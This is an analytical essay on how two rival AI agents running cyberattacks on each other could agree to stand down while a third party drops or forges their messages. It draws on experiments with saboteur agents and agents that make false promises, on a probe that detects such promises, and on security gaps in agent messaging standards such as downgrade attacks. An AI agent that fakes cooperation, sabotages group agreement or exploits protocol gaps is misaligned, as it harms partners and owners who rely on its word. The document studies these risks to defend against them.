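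The agents took turns announcing their choices. For some of them, the software reversed both the announcement and the action that counted, without telling anyone. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate fell from 97 percent of rounds with one reversed agent to 12 percent with four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals rather than from a loss of trust. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of them, only one stag hunter is left. Based on the agents' original choices, 78 percent of the rounds with four reversed agents would have succeeded.

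The agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier announcements were for stag than if none were. But the software changed the announcements and the actions together, so the experiment can't show how much damage false announcements would do alone, as when a disrupter in the dawn stand-down can forge A's message but can't rearm A's troops.

### Agents that work against agreement

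A disrupter can also join the conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers that members had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and each group had 50 rounds to finish. Even without disrupters, groups running on Qwen3-14B agreed only 67.4 percent of the time, and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed 15.8 percent of the time.

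Merely mentioning saboteurs made agreement less likely. In runs with no saboteurs, the Qwen3-14B groups agreed 75.4 percent of the time when their instructions didn't mention saboteurs, but 59.1 percent of the time when the instructions warned that there might be some.

Adding even one real saboteur to eight honest agents greatly reduced agreement. The groups mostly ran out of time, which is enough for a disrupter if there is a deadline, and rarely settled on a bad number. The voting rule was partly responsible. Ending the game took two-thirds of all the votes, so with four saboteurs every honest agent had to vote to stop. The saboteurs could not drop anyone's messages, so the experiment does not show how much more damage a disrupter with that power would do.

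A simple filter can restore agreement. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. Before each agent saw the others' proposals, software removed as many of the highest and lowest as there were saboteurs. In one set of ten runs with two saboteurs, this raised agreement from 10 percent to 100 percent. The filter also worked when the number of saboteurs was overestimated. However, the saboteurs were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, and they did not know about the filter.

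The filter needs several proposals to choose from and a channel that delivers them all. Two negotiators can't use it because each receives only one proposal, and removing that proposal would leave nothing.

### What carries over to rival agents

Most of these systems are teams with one owner and one goal. The owner can add a second route for messages, install a filter, give every agent a key or remove an agent that seems to be misbehaving. Two rivals would have to agree on each of these measures, and either might suspect that the other's proposal was a trick. When a message goes missing, a team can get the same information from any reliable source. Rivals trying to arrange a stand-down also need to know whether the other side received their message and will act on it.

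Rival agents may also find it harder to understand each other. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Hayler and colleagues in which the most advanced agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. Even copies can struggle when nobody is interfering with their messages. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a bomb-defusal game, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90 percent of the puzzles when one agent had all the information, but 41 percent when three agents each had part of it.

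Many of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates probably won't hold for current agents. It isn't obvious whether better models will favour the team or the attacker. He, Lin and colleagues found that a stronger model made a team harder to manipulate but also made an attacker more successful.

The findings about routes are the most likely to carry over, because they depend on where the messages go, not on who owns the agents. The tendency to attribute a partner's silence to its character may also carry over, and could be stronger between rivals. The evidence for this tendency is only a handful of quoted remarks.

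Tirapongprasert and colleagues found a way to tell which of a deceiver's promises were false. The agent's written reasoning did not reveal this, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could almost perfectly separate the false promises from those the agent meant to keep. They had only 25 examples of promises the deceiver meant to keep, all from one model. An owner might use such a test on its own agent, but a rival is unlikely to let others inspect its model.

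A more direct experiment would give two agents with different owners the payoffs of the stand-down game and remove one message in ten. The losses would be random in half the runs and chosen by an adversary in the other half. Researchers could then compare how often the agents stood down together, and ask each agent what it thought had happened to the missing messages.

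## How two AI agents could stand down while a third party blocks their messages

Suppose two rival organisations each run an AI agent that attacks the other's computer systems, and both now want to stop. They have agreed that at midnight each agent will end its attacks and switch off the emergency defences that have been slowing its owner's business. A third party that profits from the fight can drop messages between the agents. As in the stand-down game, an agent earns 10 if both stand down, loses 30 if it stands down alone and gets 0 if it keeps fighting.

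The protocol below is an illustration, and nobody has built it. No exchange of messages can guarantee agreement by a deadline if the disrupter can stop any of them, so the two sides settle as much as they can beforehand. Their owners meet a week earlier and agree on four things:

1. Signatures and numbers: the owners exchange keys in person, and the agents sign, number and date every message.
2. Routes: each agent sends every message over three routes that different companies run.
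3. A public record: each agent also posts its messages to a log that both can read and neither can alter.
4. Silence: if nothing arrives, the stand-down goes ahead. An agent that wants to cancel must post a signed notice and wait until the notice has been on the record for an hour before it attacks.

| Measure | What it defeats | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Forged and altered messages | Blocking, delay, eavesdropping and stolen keys |
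| Numbers and dates | Old messages sent again, and gaps in the sequence | Loss of the last message, which leaves no gap |
| Independent routes | Blocking or delay on one or two routes | Blocking on all three, or a fault they share |
| Public record | Blocking of the direct routes, and false claims about what an agent sent | A disrupter who reads the record or cuts one agent off from it |
| Agreed meaning for silence | The disrupter's reason to block or delay confirmations | A partner that fakes loss |

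None of these measures stops a provocation, such as an attack that the disrupter stages in the partner's name.

The hour's wait matters because a disrupter who gains nothing from blocking confirmations may block cancellations instead. Without the wait, one agent could cancel and start attacking while the other, having heard nothing, stood down alone. With the wait, a cancellation takes effect only after it has been on the record for an hour, so one that is kept off the record has no effect. The disrupter can still succeed by letting the notice appear and cutting the other agent off from the record for the whole hour. The two generals problem therefore remains, but only on nights when an agent wants to cancel.

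### What current standards provide

Agent2Agent (A2A), the main standard for messages between different organisations' agents, provides only part of what these two agents need. Google introduced it in April 2025, the Linux Foundation now governs it, and more than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each agent publishes a card giving its name, skills and address. Signing the card is optional, and the message format has no signature field. A signed card helps against an impostor who copies a trusted card and changes only the address. But as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, the signature shows only that the card is unaltered, and the recipient must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Owners who have exchanged keys in person have already made that decision.

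An older standard, ACP, signed each part of a message, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025). ACP has since merged into A2A, which allows extensions, so the two organisations could add signatures themselves.

They would also have to add sequence numbers. Every A2A message has a unique identifier, which lets the recipient detect a duplicate but not a missing message. The specification states that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". An agent sending updates to an address that its client has registered must attempt delivery at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures.

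An agent can list several addresses, but a client normally uses the first one it can and ignores the rest. So the organisations would have to program their agents to use all three routes, and check that the routes don't share a cable or a data centre. Running different standards on different routes could make the agents less secure. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that combining standards with different trust assumptions creates a chance of downgrade attacks, in which an attacker gets the parties to use the weaker standard. For example, a disrupter could block the two well-protected routes and leave open the one on which it can forge messages.

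A2A has no neutral public record. It can keep a history of each task, but the agent doing the task decides which messages to store, and here that agent belongs to one of the rivals.

The standard also doesn't define what silence means. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) turned the specification into a formal model with 37 states and looked for harm that participants could do while obeying every rule. One of the eleven weaknesses they found is that A2A sets no time limit on a task paused for more input or permission. An agent could therefore wait for a confirmation until long after midnight without breaking the standard.

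According to *InterSAGE* (2026), the Agent Network Protocol includes identity and encrypted communication, but most existing standards focus on helping agents find each other and exchange messages. *AgentRFC* (2026) examined five standards, including an Agent Negotiation Protocol that is vague about how a session closes. That vagueness would be a serious fault in a stand-down, because an agent couldn't tell whether its partner had finished or been cut off.

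### Two rules for silence

Suppose for now that the agents stand down all at once. At 11 p.m., both suspend their attacks and send each other a confirmation. At midnight, an agent stands down if it has received the other's confirmation. If it hasn't, it follows one of two rules. Under "hold fire" it stands down anyway, and under "resume" it goes back to attacking.

In the stand-down game, a partner has no reason to fake a lost message, because it gets 0 from attacking an agent that has stood down. A partner that fakes one must therefore have different payoffs. Suppose it gets 15 from such an attack and 10 from peace. The table shows what the honest agent receives.

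| What happens | Hold fire | Resume |
|---|---|---|
| Each confirmation has a one-in-ten chance of being lost | 10 | 5.4 |
| A disrupter blocks both confirmations | 10 | 0 |
| A disrupter blocks only the agent's own confirmation | 10 | -30 |
| The partner goes silent and attacks | -30 | 0 |
| The partner confirms, claims it heard nothing back, and attacks | -30 | -30 |

The 5.4 is an average. Under "resume", both confirmations arrive with probability 0.81, and the agent gains 10. With probability 0.09, only the partner's confirmation arrives, so the agent stands down alone and loses 30.

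If both agents hold fire when a confirmation doesn't arrive, a third party gains nothing by blocking it, because blocking helps only if one side responds by fighting. Each agent's attack software should also stop whenever it loses contact with the agent. Any Iranian launch crews that kept firing in April 2026 because they hadn't heard about the truce were in effect following the opposite rule, which is to keep fighting when no message arrives.

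Under "hold fire", a partner that is only pretending to stand down can go silent and attack an agent that has lowered its defences. "Resume" protects against that trick but not against the one in the last row, where a partner sends its own confirmation, claims the agent's never arrived and returns to attacking, as the rule allows. Under "hold fire", a lost message is not a valid reason to attack, so anyone who attacks without a valid cancellation has broken the agreement.

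If an agent thinks there is a probability f that a silent partner is faking, holding fire is worth 10 - 40f, provided an honest partner would also hold fire. The agent should therefore hold fire only if f is at most 0.25. When three messages went missing, commander B estimated f at 0.50, which is too high to justify holding fire.

The rule can also make silence more suspicious. If disrupters stop blocking messages because it no longer benefits them, the agent loses an innocent explanation for its partner's silence. In commander B's example, ruling out a disrupter would raise the probability of faking to about 0.60.

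### Standing down in small steps

The agents can reduce this exposure by standing down in ten equal steps. Each owner divides its systems into ten groups. Every half hour from 7 p.m., both agents stop attacking one group of the other's systems and switch off the defences around one group of their own. An agent gains 1 from a step that both take and loses 3 from a step it takes alone. A faking partner gains 1.5 by skipping a step that the agent takes.

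After each step, the agent checks whether the attacks on the agreed group have stopped. If they have, it takes the next step, whether or not a message has arrived. If they haven't, it stops there. The agent gets its evidence from its own systems, so the disrupter can't stop the process by dropping messages.

This table assumes that both sides keep whatever earlier steps have already earned them.

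| When the partner cheats | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| At midnight, with no steps | -30 | 15 |
| At the first of ten steps | -3 | 1.5 |
| At the fifth step | 1 | 5.5 |
| At the tenth step | 6 | 10.5 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

Standing down in stages instead of all at once reduces an agent's worst loss from 30 to 3. An agent that thinks its partner is sincere with probability p can then expect at least 10p - 3(1 - p), so starting is worthwhile if p is at least 3/13, or about 0.23, instead of 0.75. If there is a 0.60 chance that the partner is faking, the agent can expect at least 2.2 from standing down in stages, compared with -14 from doing so all at once.

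A faking partner does best by waiting until the tenth step to cheat, but cheating then earns it only 0.5 more than honesty, compared with 5 more when everything happened at midnight. The risk of losing a deposit worth 1 would therefore be enough to keep such a partner honest.

An agent that reconsiders before each step may undo this arrangement. If every faker waits until the tenth step to cheat, the agent learns nothing from nine honest steps. An agent whose trust is still 0.4 would then refuse the tenth step, because taking it is worth -1.4. A faker who foresaw this would cheat at the ninth step instead, and the same reasoning could repeat back to the first. The agent does better to commit to the whole schedule in advance, since it finishes 6 ahead even against a faker who waits until the tenth step.

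The steps also need to be roughly equal. If the last one carried nine-tenths of the stakes, an agent that stood down alone at that step would lose 27, and a partner faking cooperation would wait until then to betray it. Some hostile acts can't be divided into steps. A partner might also stop its visible attacks but keep hidden access to the agent's systems, so an agent that checks its own systems can wrongly conclude that its partner has stood down.

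Provocation also remains a problem, because the disrupter can attack a group of systems just after the partner has released it, much as an unclaimed airstrike hit Lavan on the first morning of the 2026 truce. If the agent stops after one unexplained attack, the disrupter can end the stand-down with a single attack. If the agent lets one pass, a partner that is faking can cheat twice, and the worst loss rises to 6. That risk may be worth accepting, because stopping at the first step would forfeit nearly all of the 10 that peace would bring.

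### Hotlines between governments

Rival governments have already built communication channels with failures in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It had a telegraph cable and a radio circuit, with equipment for switching promptly to radio if the cable failed. Each government prepared the tapes for decoding its own messages and delivered them through the other country's embassy in its capital, so the keys never travelled over the link.

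According to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the hotline's cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and its radio circuit went through Tangier. In 1965 a manhole fire in Maryland disabled the cable for an hour, according to a 1971 newspaper report in Papers Past. Later a farmer in Finland ploughed through the cable, and a message about prisoners in Vietnam had to go by radio.

Glenn Nordin, an army officer who translated hotline messages in the 1960s, said the break in Finland "caused us some concern" (Vergun, 2013, *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*). Operators on both sides tested the link every hour, and the Americans sent passages from a geography schoolbook because these were unlikely to offend anyone. IEEE-USA InSight credits the frequent tests and the backup circuit with preventing the cable breaks from causing a crisis.

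Hourly tests let both sides discover a fault while little depends on the link. For the same reason, the two agents could exchange routine messages during the week before the stand-down. This would also give them a record of ordinary message loss, which they would need to judge whether a later loss was deliberate.

The hotline's record is less reassuring about deliberate interference. The fire and the plough were accidents, whereas a disrupter would choose when to attack and would target the radio circuit too. The memorandum also had no rule for what either government should conclude if both circuits went silent.

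The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) proposes a more robust hotline that would link all the nuclear-armed states instead of just two. A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck. Another component, the Broker, would choose the message's route, which could be a permanently active network using several frequencies. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes the aim as a link free from "interference, spoofing, or jamming" to supplement existing hotlines.

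CATALINK's design also addresses distrust of the equipment. In 1963 each superpower gave the other telegraph machines, but a state would find it harder to accept a rival's equipment today because a computer can hide malicious code. CATALINK would use open-source components, and each state would build its own devices through suppliers it trusts. Two rival organisations could do the same with their agents' messaging software. CATALINK is still a proposal, and the Institute says it will need the support of most nuclear-armed states and ideally all of them. The network would make silence rarer, but governments would still have to agree on how to interpret it.

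### Private reassurance or a public pledge

Hotlines are private, while the two agents post their messages on a public record. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) examines when private and public messages each work better. In its model, members of two groups meet over many generations, and either group may be "bad" and always fight. A normal player gets 1 from mutual peace, loses ℓ by being peaceful against an attacker, and gets g by attacking a peaceful opponent. The threshold belief is then ℓ/(1 + ℓ - g). If ℓ is 3 and g is 0, the payoffs are those of the stand-down game divided by ten, and the threshold is 0.75. Raising g to 0.5 increases the threshold to about 0.86, because a player tempted to attack needs more reason not to.

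In the model, the older player in each meeting can give up some of its payoff to send the younger one a private reassurance. This prevents some conflicts that would start because the older player remembers, rightly or wrongly, that the other group was hostile. It does not shorten conflicts that have already started, because these end only when a young player mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens one time in twenty, a conflict lasts twenty periods on average.

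Leaks change this, because later generations learn what happened after a reassurance. If peace followed, everyone may cooperate from then on. If fighting followed, everyone may distrust reassurances from then on, and the conflict becomes permanent. Either outcome is possible even if leaks are very rare. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better than private channels if institutions can get people to treat a single success as a reason to keep cooperating, or if publicity prevents enough new conflicts to make up for prolonging others. Otherwise they recommend private channels.

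The model probably makes reassurance look too attractive. It assigns a payoff of 0 to a sender who holds fire against a bad group, but under the model's own payoffs that sender should lose ℓ, the loss an agent suffers when it holds fire and its partner is faking. The argument about leaks is therefore more useful to the two agents than the model's estimate of when a reassurance is worth sending.

The agents should probably publish the agreement and every step that both have completed, but discuss suspected breaches in private. A public record of a failed step might convince each organisation's managers that the other side can't be trusted, even if a disrupter had staged the failure. But the disrupter can also read the public record and could time a provocation for the next step, so the agents could encrypt their entries about coming steps and publish the contents only after both have taken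 those steps.

### Whether an agent may hold fire on silence

The main objection to holding fire is that an agent may not have the authority to do so. An agent that is supposed to protect its owner's systems would lower their defences without having heard from the other side.

Asking the owner at midnight would give the disrupter another channel to block. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request authorisation, but Ghumare notes that agents can't assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task. The standard sets no time limit on the pause, so it could outlast the deadline. Lotfi and colleagues found that when a request passes through several agents, A2A does not pass on the identity of whoever started the chain, so an owner may not know whose request it is approving.

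The owners can avoid this by approving the rule in advance, when they meet to exchange keys. They can limit the approval by listing the ten groups of systems, capping the acceptable loss at 6 and specifying the evidence that ends the obligation, such as a signed cancellation or a second attack on a released group. An agent that holds fire within those limits is carrying out its owner's decision. Each owner can also give the other a signed copy, so both agents know their partner is allowed to hold fire.

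Owners who agree to this give up the ability to send their agents back to attacking immediately. Some may refuse, especially if they think an attack is imminent. But the hour's wait applies only to resuming attacks, so an owner can still order its agent to stop at any time.
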